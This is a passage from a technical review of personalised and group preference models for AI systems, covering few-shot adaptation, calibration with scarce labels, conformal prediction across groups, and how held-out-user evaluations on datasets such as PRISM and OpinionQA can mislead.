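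where $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the covariance matrices of the task weights in training and in use, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The measure divides the variation in use by the variation in training, direction by direction. Suppose the training groups' weights have a variance of 9 on length and 1 on warmth. A population whose members differ only over warmth then gets a value nine times as high as one whose members differ equally strongly, but only over length. The full measure also allows for noise and for limited examples and tasks. When Letey and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer on many different task distributions, the full measure ranked them by error almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The simpler one reached 0.96.

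They also found that adding distinct training tasks could increase the error on test tasks in the directions that varied least in training. This is probably because the model learns more precisely which directions usually vary, and then discounts the others more heavily. If preference models behave the same way, a larger survey of the same populations could make predictions worse for a population missing from it.

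### What few-shot accuracy costs

The prior that fails on unfamiliar groups also makes it possible to adapt from a few answers. Least squares can find ten weights exactly from ten noise-free examples, but fewer examples leave some weights undetermined. Goddard and colleagues' specialised networks beat least squares with short contexts on tasks inside the cap they were trained on, because they had learned roughly where the weights would be. The general networks performed much like least squares. With long contexts, the specialised networks' advantage could disappear, and the network trained on the 15-degree cap did worse than least squares even on familiar tasks.

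The yes/no example makes the exchange concrete. The table compares the program that knows only the 90 and 60 per cent groups with one that treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Each entry is the average error of the predicted rate, in percentage points:

| Program | Training groups, 5 answers | Training groups, 20 answers | 30 per cent group, 5 answers | 30 per cent group, 20 answers |
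|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows two groups | 8 | 2 | 32 | 30 |
| Assumes any rate | 12 | 7 | 12 | 8 |

A developer who tests only on groups like those in training will always choose the first program, because the second scores 4 or 5 points lower on those groups. But the second scores at least 20 points higher on the unfamiliar group.

In richer tasks, a general predictor can need far more data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calculates the losses of ideal predictors on sequences with a hidden task. The best predictor that relied on the training tasks came close to its final performance after about 100 observations, while the general predictor took about 10,000 to become comparable. No chatbot user will answer 10,000 questions, so a preference model has to rely to some extent on patterns it learned in training.

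Specialising can help even when the developer knows exactly which tasks to expect. Letey and colleagues show that, when training tasks are scarce, concentrating them on the few directions that matter most can give a lower average error than sampling them as they occur in use, though too much concentration reverses the gain. Because the error is averaged over the expected tasks, it may fall while predictions get worse for people whose preferences lie in the neglected directions.

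### From artificial tasks to people

None of these experiments used human preferences, so any conclusions drawn from them about preference models are inferences. The qualitative lessons seem likely to apply to methods that learn from examples in the input, such as Group Preference Optimization and Few-Shot Preference Optimization, which rely on a learned prior when the context is short. The reward-feature model has no learned prior over weights to limit it, but a missing feature limits it in much the same way.

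The figure of 120 degrees can't be assumed to hold for the surveyed populations, because nobody has measured how wide a "cap" they cover. One could compute the angles between the weights a model fits to different users, but those angles would reflect only the features the model has learned. They would also look too large, because weights fitted to 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, are noisy.

Preference data are also much less informative than the data in these experiments. Goddard and colleagues gave their networks 50 examples with numerical outputs, and without noise the first ten determine the weights. A choice between two responses yields at most one bit, and people choose inconsistently. Noise raised the threshold from 120 to 135 degrees, so preference models may need even broader coverage, if they have such a threshold at all. They could also have too few training groups. The first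 experiments with Group Preference Optimization trained on at most 18 groups, near the lower end of the range in which Goddard and colleagues found that training on widely scattered tasks gave poor results even within the region covered by training.

People have much in common, so the surveyed cap may be narrow but still useful. Suppose everyone's weights consist of a shared part of length 1, covering qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and a personal part of length 0.5 at right angles to it. Everyone then lies 27 degrees from the centre. A model trained on these people would probably be specialised, but it could still serve a missing population that has the same shared part and differs in familiar ways. A population is at risk if it weighs the shared qualities differently or cares about something on which the surveyed groups hardly vary.

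## Calibration from a handful of examples

Poor predictions for an unfamiliar population would do less harm if the model attached low confidence to them. A developer could then collect more answers or choose a cautious reply. This depends on calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model states and the frequencies that occur. For pairwise choices, *RewardUQ* (2026) defines it as

$$P(\text{first response chosen}\mid\text{model predicts }p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

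If a model gives the first response a 70 per cent chance in each of 100 pairs, people should choose it in about 70 of them. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, which Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, write as

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

The formula groups the $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and, for each bin $b$, compares the average confidence with the share of predictions that were correct. A low calibration error can hide failures in small groups, just as high average accuracy can, and it doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. For example, if the order of the two responses is random, a model that always predicts 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated.

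A model is calibrated to a group when the spread of its survey answers matches the spread of the group's. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the availability of products from other parts of the world, to which 50 per cent of a group answer very good, 30 per cent somewhat good, 10 per cent somewhat bad and 10 per cent very bad. The paper scores a model by the Jensen–Shannon distance between its distribution and the group's, averaged over questions. Ordinary preference training does badly on this measure because opposite choices within a group partly cancel out, and Yao and colleagues found that the trained model leans towards the majority.

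### Disagreement and ignorance

Suppose a model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a member of a new group will answer yes. That prediction could reflect good evidence that the group is evenly split, or a lack of evidence about which way it leans, so that 90 per cent yes and 10 per cent yes are equally likely. Statisticians call uncertainty due to disagreement within the group aleatoric and uncertainty due to lack of evidence epistemic. More answers from the group reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

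If $q$ is the unknown share of the group that says yes and $p$ is its expected value, the variance of one member's answer splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{disagreement}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

For the group known to be evenly split, this is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. For the group whose leaning is unknown, it is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. A single answer distribution contains only $p$, which is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Yet the evenly split group may be best served by a reply that covers both views, while a few more answers would show which way the other group leans.

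One remedy is to have the model output a range, such as 48 to 52 per cent for the split group and 10 to 90 per cent for the unknown one. *RewardUQ* counts such bounds as calibrated if the true probability always lies within them. But nobody observes the true probability for a single pair of responses, so testing the bounds requires comparing them with frequencies over many pairs.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that two or more independent answers per case can help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. With one answer per case, the record is half yes and half no whether every group is evenly split or half the groups lean strongly towards yes and half towards no. With two answers per case, members agree 50 per cent of the time in the evenly split groups and 82 per cent of the time in the groups that lean strongly. National surveys provide many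 answers to each question. PRISM mostly doesn't, because its participants wrote their own prompts and so judged different responses. The amount of data needed also grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of answers. A question with four options has 16 combinations of two answers and 64 of three.

If 70 per cent of a group's answers are yes, 70 per cent of members may always say yes while the rest never do, or every member may say yes 70 per cent of the time. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) train a model to distinguish these cases. It learns a separate answer distribution for each of several beliefs and combines them according to how common each belief is. On benchmarks that included opinions and conversation safety, the model had the lowest error both overall and for the worst-served group. But in use it receives only the question,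 so a population with a different mix of beliefs gets the same prediction as everyone else.

### Confidence inherited from training

A model can be perfectly calibrated on its training groups but badly overconfident about a new one. Suppose that on one type of question the share of yes answers averages 70 per cent across the training groups, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For an exact Bayesian learner with a standard (beta) prior, the training groups then count as much as about 83 answers from the new group. If 30 per cent of the new group would say yes, and it provides 20 answers of which six are yes, the learner predicts 62 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, which puts the true share almost seven standard deviations from the prediction.

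If the training groups had varied by 20 points instead of 5, they would count for as much as about four answers. The same 20 answers would then give a prediction of 37 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both learners are calibrated on average for groups like those in their own training, so a test on held-out groups would show no miscalibration in either. The narrow learner's prior covers every possible rate, whereas the earlier program's prior covered only two kinds of group, but 20 answers are still too few to outweigh it. For the same reason, the narrow learner's predictions would vary too little between countries.

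The functions that turn scores into probabilities can add to the problem. *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (Willette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers that compare a new image with the average of a few examples from each class. These classifiers should be uncertain about an image far from every class. But softmax, which converts the scores to probabilities, depends only on differences between scores, so a classifier can be just as confident about this image as about one close to a class. The Bradley–Terry model also depends only on score differences, so it can give confident odds on two responses that both differ greatly from anything the user has judged, if their scores are far enough apart.

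A model that stops learning can become overconfident when people's preferences change. *PEARL* (2026) studies preferences that partly reverse over time. After the reversal, a model that had stopped learning kept predicting rewards of 0.9 to 1.0, but the observed reward was near 0.55 whatever the model predicted. Models that kept learning had calibration errors below 0.03, but they received a continuing stream of feedback, which a new group with 20 answers doesn't provide.

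### What twenty labels can measure

With 20 yes-or-no labels, the standard error of a frequency near 50 per cent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{20}}=0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. Suppose a model gives a response a 70 per cent chance in each of 20 pairs and the group chooses it in 12. The observed 60 per cent is within one standard error of the prediction, so the model could be well calibrated or off by 20 points or more. A standard error of 2.5 points would take 400 labels. The guaranteed margins from Hoeffding's inequality, given earlier, are wider still.

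Sorting the labels into bins makes this worse. If 20 predictions are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin contains two labels, and the observed frequency in a bin can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The calibration error adds up absolute differences, so chance errors don't cancel out. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average measured error of about 23 percentage points.

Twenty labels are also too few to correct the model's calibration. A common correction, Platt scaling, replaces a score difference $s$ with $as+b$ before the logistic function turns it into a probability. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of a benchmark and measured a calibration error of 2.76 per cent on the other half. A new group has far less data to fit them on. Suppose its true $a$ is 1, $b$ is fixed at 0 and typical score differences are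 1. Estimating $a$ from twenty labels then gives a standard error of about 0.5. The 95 per cent range for $a$ is 0 to 2, so a prediction of 73 per cent could be corrected to anything from 50 to 88 per cent.

A correction for one group therefore has to use data from other groups, either those the model was trained on or a separate set reserved for calibration.

### Learning uncertainty from examples in the input

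Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether transformers can learn how uncertain to be. Each task was a linear rule with its own weights and its own level of noise. The network received up to 100 examples and had to predict the next output, $\hat y$, along with the typical size of its error, $\hat\sigma$. Training minimised

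$$\log\hat\sigma+\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

The first term penalizes stating a large uncertainty every time, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty. The best possible $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sum of the remaining uncertainty about the rule and the expected noise. Two networks, one trained on a pool of 4,096 tasks and the other on 65,536, both came close to the exact Bayesian answer on new tasks from the training distribution.

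Liu and colleagues then tested the networks on tasks with noise of standard deviation about 0.5, 2 and 4, compared with about 1 in training. An exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior moved towards the correct noise level as it saw more examples, because that prior gave every level some probability. The transformers' predictions differed from this predictor's when the shift was large, but less so for milder shifts and for the network trained on more tasks. Near-optimal calibration on familiar tasks therefore did not show that the networks were carrying out Bayesian inference.

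Even the exact predictor would be overconfident at first. Its prior on the noise counts for about as much as 40 observations. If it already knew the weights and the true noise level was 4, it would estimate the noise at about 2.5 after 20 examples and 3.5 after 100. In preference data, noise roughly corresponds to how inconsistently people choose. Preference models would probably need more examples to estimate it, since a yes-or-no choice doesn't show the size of an error.

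Earlier work had found that transformers perform poorly when the inputs are distributed differently from those in training. Liu and colleagues largely overcame this by randomly scaling the inputs separately for each training sequence. The resulting network handled four new input distributions, including one with four times the usual variance.

A network trained on at most 44 examples stayed close to the Bayesian answer with up to 100, provided it received no information about each example's position. With GPT-2's standard position information, uncertainty estimates became much worse beyond 44 examples. Networks trained only on 45 or more examples did badly with fewer than 20, even without position information. This suggests that a preference model meant for users with 10 answers should be trained on contexts that short. Group Preference Optimization does this for groups, training on 10 to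 100 context examples without position information.

### Training for calibration

Meta-learning can also target calibration directly. Bohdal and colleagues replace the bins and the count of correct answers in the calibration error with smooth approximations, so that gradient descent can minimise it. An inner loop trains the classifier as usual, while an outer loop adjusts how strongly training softens the labels (a target of 100 per cent for the right class might become 95) to improve calibration on separate validation data. For one network on a standard set of small images, the calibration error fell from 4.2 to 1.4 per cent. The researchers point out that the outer loop could prepare a model for unfamiliar domains if the validation data came from different domains than the training data. That requires several training domains or a realistic simulation of the shift, and simulating a population's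 preferences realistically requires some knowledge of them.

*Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (Iwata and Kumagai, 2023) uses 10 to 30 examples per task, which is closer to what would be available for a new group. Its model makes a numerical prediction with an error range, then corrects the range using the same examples. Training on many tasks determines how smooth the correction should be and how far to trust it. With 10 examples, the calibration error was 0.111 on North American climate data and 0.094 on grocery sales, compared with 0.139 and 0.184 for a similar model without the correction. The error hardly changed on school examination scores. Setting some of the 10 examples aside for the correction made the combined error on the climate data much worse, because too few remained for the prediction. The test tasks were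 a random fifth of each dataset, so the results apply to new tasks from the same dataset, not to tasks from elsewhere.

Willette and colleagues tested their classifier on corrupted images and on images from classes missing from the examples. The classifier learns from many tasks how widely the examples of a class tend to scatter, and its predictions become less certain as an image gets further from every class. For handwritten characters from missing classes, the calibration error fell from 69 to 34 per cent in tasks with five classes and five examples of each, which is still large. Like the earlier check on a network's internal states, this distance rule responds to unfamiliar inputs, so it may miss a new population that gives unfamiliar answers to familiar questions.

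### Calibration error on new users

Lee and colleagues report calibration for their 2026 variational reward model, which represents each user by a probability distribution. To predict a choice, the model divides the score difference by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, where $s^2$ measures how much the base functions that matter to the user disagree. A score difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance that the user picks the higher-scoring response when $s^2=0$, but only 65 per cent when $s^2=4$. The table compares the model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that ignores who is choosing. The PersonalLLM dataset has simulated users, and TL;DR contains comparisons of summaries, with 100 or 150 training comparisons per user.

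| Dataset | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, variational | Brier score, ordinary | Brier score, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.046 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.240 | 0.224 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.260 | 0.239 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 0 or 1. It reflects accuracy as well as calibration, and a model that always predicts 50 per cent scores 0.25. By this measure, the predictions on PRISM were only modestly informative despite their low calibration error. On TL;DR with 100 comparisons, the ordinary model did worse than always predicting 50 per cent.

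These figures combine users who were in training with users who were not, so they don't show how well the model is calibrated for new users alone. The new users also came from random splits of the same datasets. The improvement may not extend to unusual people, because when a user's weight is almost entirely on one base function, $s^2$ is close to zero and the model doesn't reduce its confidence. As the earlier example showed, this can happen to a user far outside all the reference distributions.

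*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the calibration of reward models on a popular benchmark and extends the concept of calibration to rankings of several responses. But no one appears to have measured the calibration error of a personalised or group preference model on a population missing from its training data.

### Past groups as calibration points

Conformal prediction does not need the model's probabilities to be trustworthy. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model leads to larger sets.

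Suppose a model predicts the share of a country's adults who agree with a statement. A developer tests it on 14 countries left out of training and records the size of each error. If the next country is exchangeable with these 14, meaning that every ordering of the 15 errors is equally likely, its error has at least a 12 in 15, or 80 per cent, chance of being no larger than the twelfth-smallest of the 14. If that twelfth-smallest error is 18 points and the model predicts 60 per cent for the new country, the prediction set runs from 42 to 78 per cent.

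The number of countries limits the coverage such a set can guarantee. With 14 past countries, the new country's error has a 1 in 15 chance of being the largest, so a set based on the largest past error can guarantee at most 14/15 coverage, about 93 per cent. A higher guarantee would require including every possible answer. Avoiding this takes at least 19 countries for 95 per cent coverage and 99 countries for 99 per cent.

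Surveying more people per country doesn't raise this limit. Answers from the same country resemble one another, so 1,000 respondents in each of 14 countries are not 14,000 exchangeable cases. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) solve this by drawing one observation at random from each group, which makes the draws exchangeable with an observation from a new group. Their intervals that exclude both unusually low and unusually high values guarantee even less coverage, at most 13/15 with 14 groups.

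Using a single draw wastes data and makes the result depend on luck. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep every observation but give each of the $K$ calibration groups the same total weight, $1/(K+1)$. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to a hypothetical infinite error, so having fewer groups still lowers the coverage that finite intervals can guarantee. With 14 groups, the limit is still 14/15. Fewer groups also meant wider intervals in their simulation, which had a coverage target of 80 per cent. With 10 groups, the intervals had an average width of 5.4 and covered 86 per cent of new cases, compared with 3.8 and 81 per cent with 50 groups.

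Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, combine this approach with meta-learning. They use some past tasks to train a model that scores possible answers and predicts, from a few examples of a new task, the threshold for accepting an answer. They use other past tasks to calculate how much to adjust that threshold to reach the target. In an image test with ten classes and 16 examples of each, ordinary conformal sets with a 95 per cent target contained all ten classes, since 16 examples support an informative guarantee of at most 16/17, or 94 per cent. The meta-learned sets contained 3.8 classes on average and included the correct one 95 per cent of the time. When groups are scarce, dividing them between training and calibration lowers the highest informative guarantee, which falls to 7/8 if a developer uses seven of 14 countries for each.

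Like the earlier bounds, these guarantees all hold on average across groups, not for each group. Fisch and colleagues show that coverage for each task approaches the target as that task's examples accumulate, if the threshold predictor converges on the right value, but this is little help for a group with 20 answers.

The coverage guarantee does not hold for an unrepresented population because exchangeability fails. If the model's errors are normally distributed and twice as large for that population as for the calibration groups, a set designed for 90 per cent coverage contains the true value only 59 per cent of the time. This drop can't be detected from the set's width, which stays the same.

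The population's own labels can replace the missing assumption. If the developer keeps 20 of them out of adaptation and uses them for calibration, a 90 per cent coverage guarantee holds for new cases drawn from the same people and questions. The guarantee is an average over possible draws of 20 labels, and about one draw in twenty leaves the true coverage below 78 per cent. The prediction sets may also be of little use for pairwise choices. Lee and colleagues' model correctly predicts about 62 per cent of choices by new PRISM users. If its confidence did not indicate which predictions were right, the set would have to contain both responses for about three quarters of pairs to reach 90 per cent coverage.

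## Tests on groups and users held out at random

A test on groups or users held out at random supports claims only about the pool they were drawn from. A good result may not support even those claims, because a model can predict a new group's answers well without adapting to that group. Its training data may have included other people's answers to the same questions, or it may have learned what almost everyone prefers.

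### Held-out Americans and held-out countries

Zhao and colleagues ran the first group-level tests in 2023, using Group Preference Optimization. They used the answers of 22 American demographic groups to 500 OpinionQA questions on which such groups often disagree, and the answers of 14 countries to about 2,550 GlobalOpinionQA questions. They trained on 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the groups and tested on the rest, with three random seeds for each split. They took embeddings from two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B-chat. Each held-out group supplied 15 context examples in the Alpaca tests and 20 in the Llama tests.

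Averaged over both language models and all three splits, similarity to the groups' real answers was higher than with the next-best method, by 7.1 per cent for American groups and 8.4 per cent for countries. For American groups, the next-best method was a language model fine-tuned on the training groups, with each group's example answers in the prompt. Methods that learned only from the test group's 15 or 20 answers did worse. A language model without fine-tuning made worse predictions with those answers in its prompt than with no information about the group.

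The table gives similarities for the version with Alpaca. These are Wasserstein similarities for American groups and Jensen–Shannon similarities for countries, so figures are comparable only within a column or between the first two columns.

| Share of groups in training | American groups | American groups, with descriptions | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.798 |
| 60% | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.820 |
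| 80% | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.799 |

Adding a description of the group lowered the similarity in every split. Predictions for Americans improved as the number of training groups grew, but predictions for countries did not improve steadily. Chance could easily hide a steady improvement, since an 80 per cent split leaves only three countries for testing.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of context examples for Nigeria. Group Preference Optimization improved with fewer than ten examples, while separate training on Nigeria's answers brought slower gains. Adaptation can therefore be fast for one country, but one country's results don't show how typical that is.

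A further test covered individuals, with 100 respondents from each of 15 American polls and 30 questions per respondent. After training on 40 per cent of the respondents, the network received 12 answers from each of the others and predicted the remaining 18. It was more accurate than the alternatives across the 15 polls.

### Shared questions and shared respondents

Holding out a group keeps its answers out of training, but not the questions it is tested on. In each training step, Group Preference Optimization splits all of a training group's questions into context examples and targets, so over many steps the network is trained on every question. Zhao and colleagues note that the groups share the same survey questions, and they don't describe keeping any questions out of training. The network had therefore probably seen each test question many times, with the answers of up to 18 other groups.

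Learning the national split can help a great deal in predicting a held-out group's answers. For example, Americans as a whole might split 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four ordered options, while a held-out group splits 50, 28, 15 and 7. A model that ignores the context examples and repeats the national split would score a similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for predicting equal shares for all four options.

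The comparison methods in the paper don't include the average of the training groups, so the results don't show how much of the 0.946 comes from adaptation. Some of it probably does. For example, on a question about climate change, the network raised its prediction for the first option when the context examples came from Hindus, which brought the prediction closer to their real answers. For Americans, the next-best method learned from the same training groups, so familiarity with the questions also can't easily explain the network's lead over it. But that familiarity may explain much of the lead over methods that saw only the test group's own answers.

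Overlap between the American groups could also account for part of the rise from 0.920 to 0.946. If men and women are both in training, almost everyone in the held-out categories has contributed answers under one of those two labels. This happens in 16 per cent of random splits with nine of the 22 categories in training and 66 per cent with 18, so the overlap grows with the number of training groups. Countries share no respondents, and their similarities did not rise steadily.

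### New questions for new groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, avoided the problem of shared questions. They fine-tuned language models on how the same 22 American groups answered 3,229 other questions from Pew's panel (the SubPOP dataset). They then tested the models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The prompt contains only the question and the group's name, such as people who live in the South, and none of the group's answers.

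The table gives average Wasserstein distances for the 22 groups, where lower is better. The figures before fine-tuning are for the best of the prompts tried. The last row is the distance between the survey's respondents and random resamples of them, which estimates the unavoidable error.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
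| Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B before fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

To compare groups, Suh and colleagues measured the gap between the original model's distance and the resampling distance, then calculated what percentage of it fine-tuning closed. For people aged 65 and over, fine-tuning reduced the distance from 0.195 to 0.115 and the resampling distance was 0.013, so it closed 44 per cent of the gap. With Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning closed an average of 46.7 per cent of the gap for the 22 training groups, 44.7 per cent for the four age groups, none of which were in training, and 43.1 per cent for other groups missing from training. The improvement for people who call themselves very conservative was among the largest,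 at 55.5 per cent, although training included only the broader category of conservatives.

Part of this improvement comes from learning how Americans in general answer poll questions, which isn't specific to any group. Suh and colleagues therefore checked whether the group's name affected the predictions. Real respondents disagree more the further apart they are in education. The fine-tuned model's predictions showed a similar pattern across six levels of education, four of which were missing from training, but the original model's predictions did not. The fine-tuned model thus uses group names it wasn't trained on, but this check doesn't measure how much of the improvement is group-specific.

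Overlap between the held-out groups and the training groups remains a problem. People over 65 are also men or women, Democrats or Republicans, and they answered Pew's training questions under those labels. The underlying language model's pretraining text also contains a great deal about older and very conservative Americans. The results are therefore good evidence about familiar American categories missing from the fine-tuning data, but little evidence about populations that the pretraining text barely covers.

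A rough comparison suggests that a new question may be harder than a new group. Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B had an average distance of 0.106 on new questions for the 22 groups it had trained on. Group Preference Optimization had a similarity of 0.946, or a distance of about 0.054, on groups it had not trained on but questions it had probably seen. The comparison is rough because Group Preference Optimization also received 15 of the group's answers.

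### New users in PRISM

Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on individual choices. They kept the 1,287 PRISM users who had at least six conversations and divided them at random into seen users, who supplied training data, and unseen users. They used half of each user's data for training or adaptation and the other half for testing. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
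|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 64.0% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 65.2% |

Meta Reward Modeling did best, with 65.2 per cent accuracy on unseen users against 64.2 per cent for the ordinary model. Some of that lead comes from the newer embeddings. With the older embeddings, which most of the other methods used, the lead was 0.7 points, and accuracy varied by about half a point between splits. None of the five earlier personalised methods that Cai and colleagues tested beat the ordinary model by more than 0.3 points on unseen users.

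Meta Reward Modeling was also tested on comparisons of Reddit summaries by 40 annotators, who had each supplied thousands of choices. With 100 training comparisons from each seen annotator and 50 from each new one, it predicted 69.0 per cent of the new annotators' choices correctly using the older embeddings, compared with 67.8 per cent for the ordinary model. More data per person seems to help, but the lead is still small.

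The almost equal accuracy for seen and unseen users might look like evidence that adaptation transfers well to new people. But the ordinary model has an equally small gap, and it doesn't adapt to anyone. If the two sets of users are equally predictable without adaptation, then

$$A_{\text{seen}}-A_{\text{unseen}}=G_{\text{seen}}-G_{\text{unseen}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $G$ is the gain from adapting to the user. The gap is zero if adaptation works equally well for both sets, and also if it does nothing for either.

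A test has to report accuracy without adaptation as well, preferably for the same model, because the gap between seen and unseen users doesn't show how much adaptation helped. Suppose two models both score 64 per cent without adaptation. After adaptation, one scores 74 per cent for seen users and 72 per cent for unseen ones, and the other scores 64.5 per cent for both. The second model has the smaller gap, but the first gained 10 points for seen users and 80 per cent of that for unseen ones.

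Cai and colleagues don't report how their model performs on unseen users with its starting weights, before adaptation. The ordinary model is an imperfect substitute for this comparison because it also differs in its base functions and training objective. They find that accuracy rises with the number of examples from each new user, which suggests that adaptation helps.

Their ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, suggests that meta-learning also prevents personalisation from reducing accuracy. When they fitted each user's weights separately, without a meta-learned starting point, accuracy on unseen users fell to 63.1 per cent, about a point below the ordinary model. Taking small steps from a good starting point limits how much a few noisy comparisons can distort the weights, but it also limits how much the model can learn about an unusual user.

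### The worst-served tenth of users

Averages can hide people for whom the model fails, so Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the users it predicted worst. In the ablation, which used the older embeddings, the full model's accuracy averaged 37.9 per cent on the tenth of unseen users it predicted worst. This is well below random guessing, so the model seems to get these people's preferences backwards.

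Selecting the users with the lowest accuracy after the test produces low figures even if every user is equally predictable. Suppose the model has a 65 per cent chance of predicting any choice correctly and each user has ten test pairs. By chance alone, it will get four or fewer right for nearly one user in ten. Its average accuracy on the worst tenth of users will be 37 per cent.

The table extends this calculation to larger shares of users and to 15 test pairs. It treats the pairs as independent.

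| Users | Reported | Chance alone, 10 pairs | Chance alone, 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 37.9% | 37% | 43% |
| Worst fifth | 43.9% | 44% | 48% |
| Worst half | 53.2% | 53% | 55% |

Cai and colleagues don't give the number of test pairs per user. In a different split of PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 per user and a minimum of 8. Pairs from one user are often not independent, because several of them share the same chosen response and differ only in the rejected one, so 15 pairs may carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

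Chance could therefore explain all of the reported figures, though the model may still serve some users worse than others. If each user had 15 independent test pairs, real differences between users would account for about 5 of the 27 points between the worst tenth and the average, and chance would account for the rest.

A better method is to identify the worst users from half of each user's test pairs and measure their accuracy on the other half. If their low scores were bad luck, accuracy on the second half would return to about 65 per cent. Testing people who supply many more choices would also help. The Reddit annotators have about 1,900 test pairs each, so chance typically moves an individual's accuracy by only one point. But only 20 annotators were held out, so the worst tenth is two people.

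### What the personal weights add

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, provides the comparison missing from most earlier tests. It writes each user's weights as

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u,$$

where $\bar w$ is the same for everyone and gives the population direction, and $\delta_u$ is personal. After training, the researchers set every $\delta_u$ to zero and test the model again. Nothing else changes, so any loss of accuracy measures what the personal terms contributed.

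On data from 200 Community Alignment annotators, removing the personal terms changed the full model's accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The model scored 3.0 points higher than the existing reward model that supplied its embeddings, but the whole improvement came from a better population direction. The annotators had a median of 225 comparisons each, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the result. It was the same for the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons, and when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps personal terms small. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

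To test on new users, they froze all shared parameters and fitted only $\delta_u$ for the 60 held-out annotators. The last column includes the standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction | After adaptation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
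| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat the population direction. With five examples it did 1.2 points worse, but that difference is no larger than the variation between seeds, so the evidence that adaptation did not help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt.

The conclusion depends on the baseline. The existing reward model scored 63.8 per cent on the same users, 1.6 points below the adapted model after five comparisons. A developer who used the existing model as the baseline might credit the improvement to personalisation, although the model would have done better without it.

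### Could the method have missed real differences?

A null result is informative only if the method can detect personal preferences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by creating 60 artificial users who judged the same responses but weighted ten qualities differently. A single direction fitted to all the users predicted 52 per cent of choices, while separate directions fitted to each user predicted 91 per cent.

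They then took the real PRISM embeddings and planted a preference that half the users held and the other half held in reverse. With 15 comparisons per user, personal directions predicted 88 per cent of choices, and a shared direction predicted 57 per cent. Without the planted preference, personal directions did slightly worse than the shared one, with 54 per cent against 57.

The planted preferences were strong. The weakest one added a signal half as large as the typical difference between the embeddings of two responses. If such differences were spread evenly over the embeddings' 4,096 dimensions, the component in any one direction would typically be about 1/64 of the total. The planted signal would then be about 30 times larger than that component. Eldagla and colleagues say they could have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the embeddings represent differently. They tested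 only one set of embeddings.

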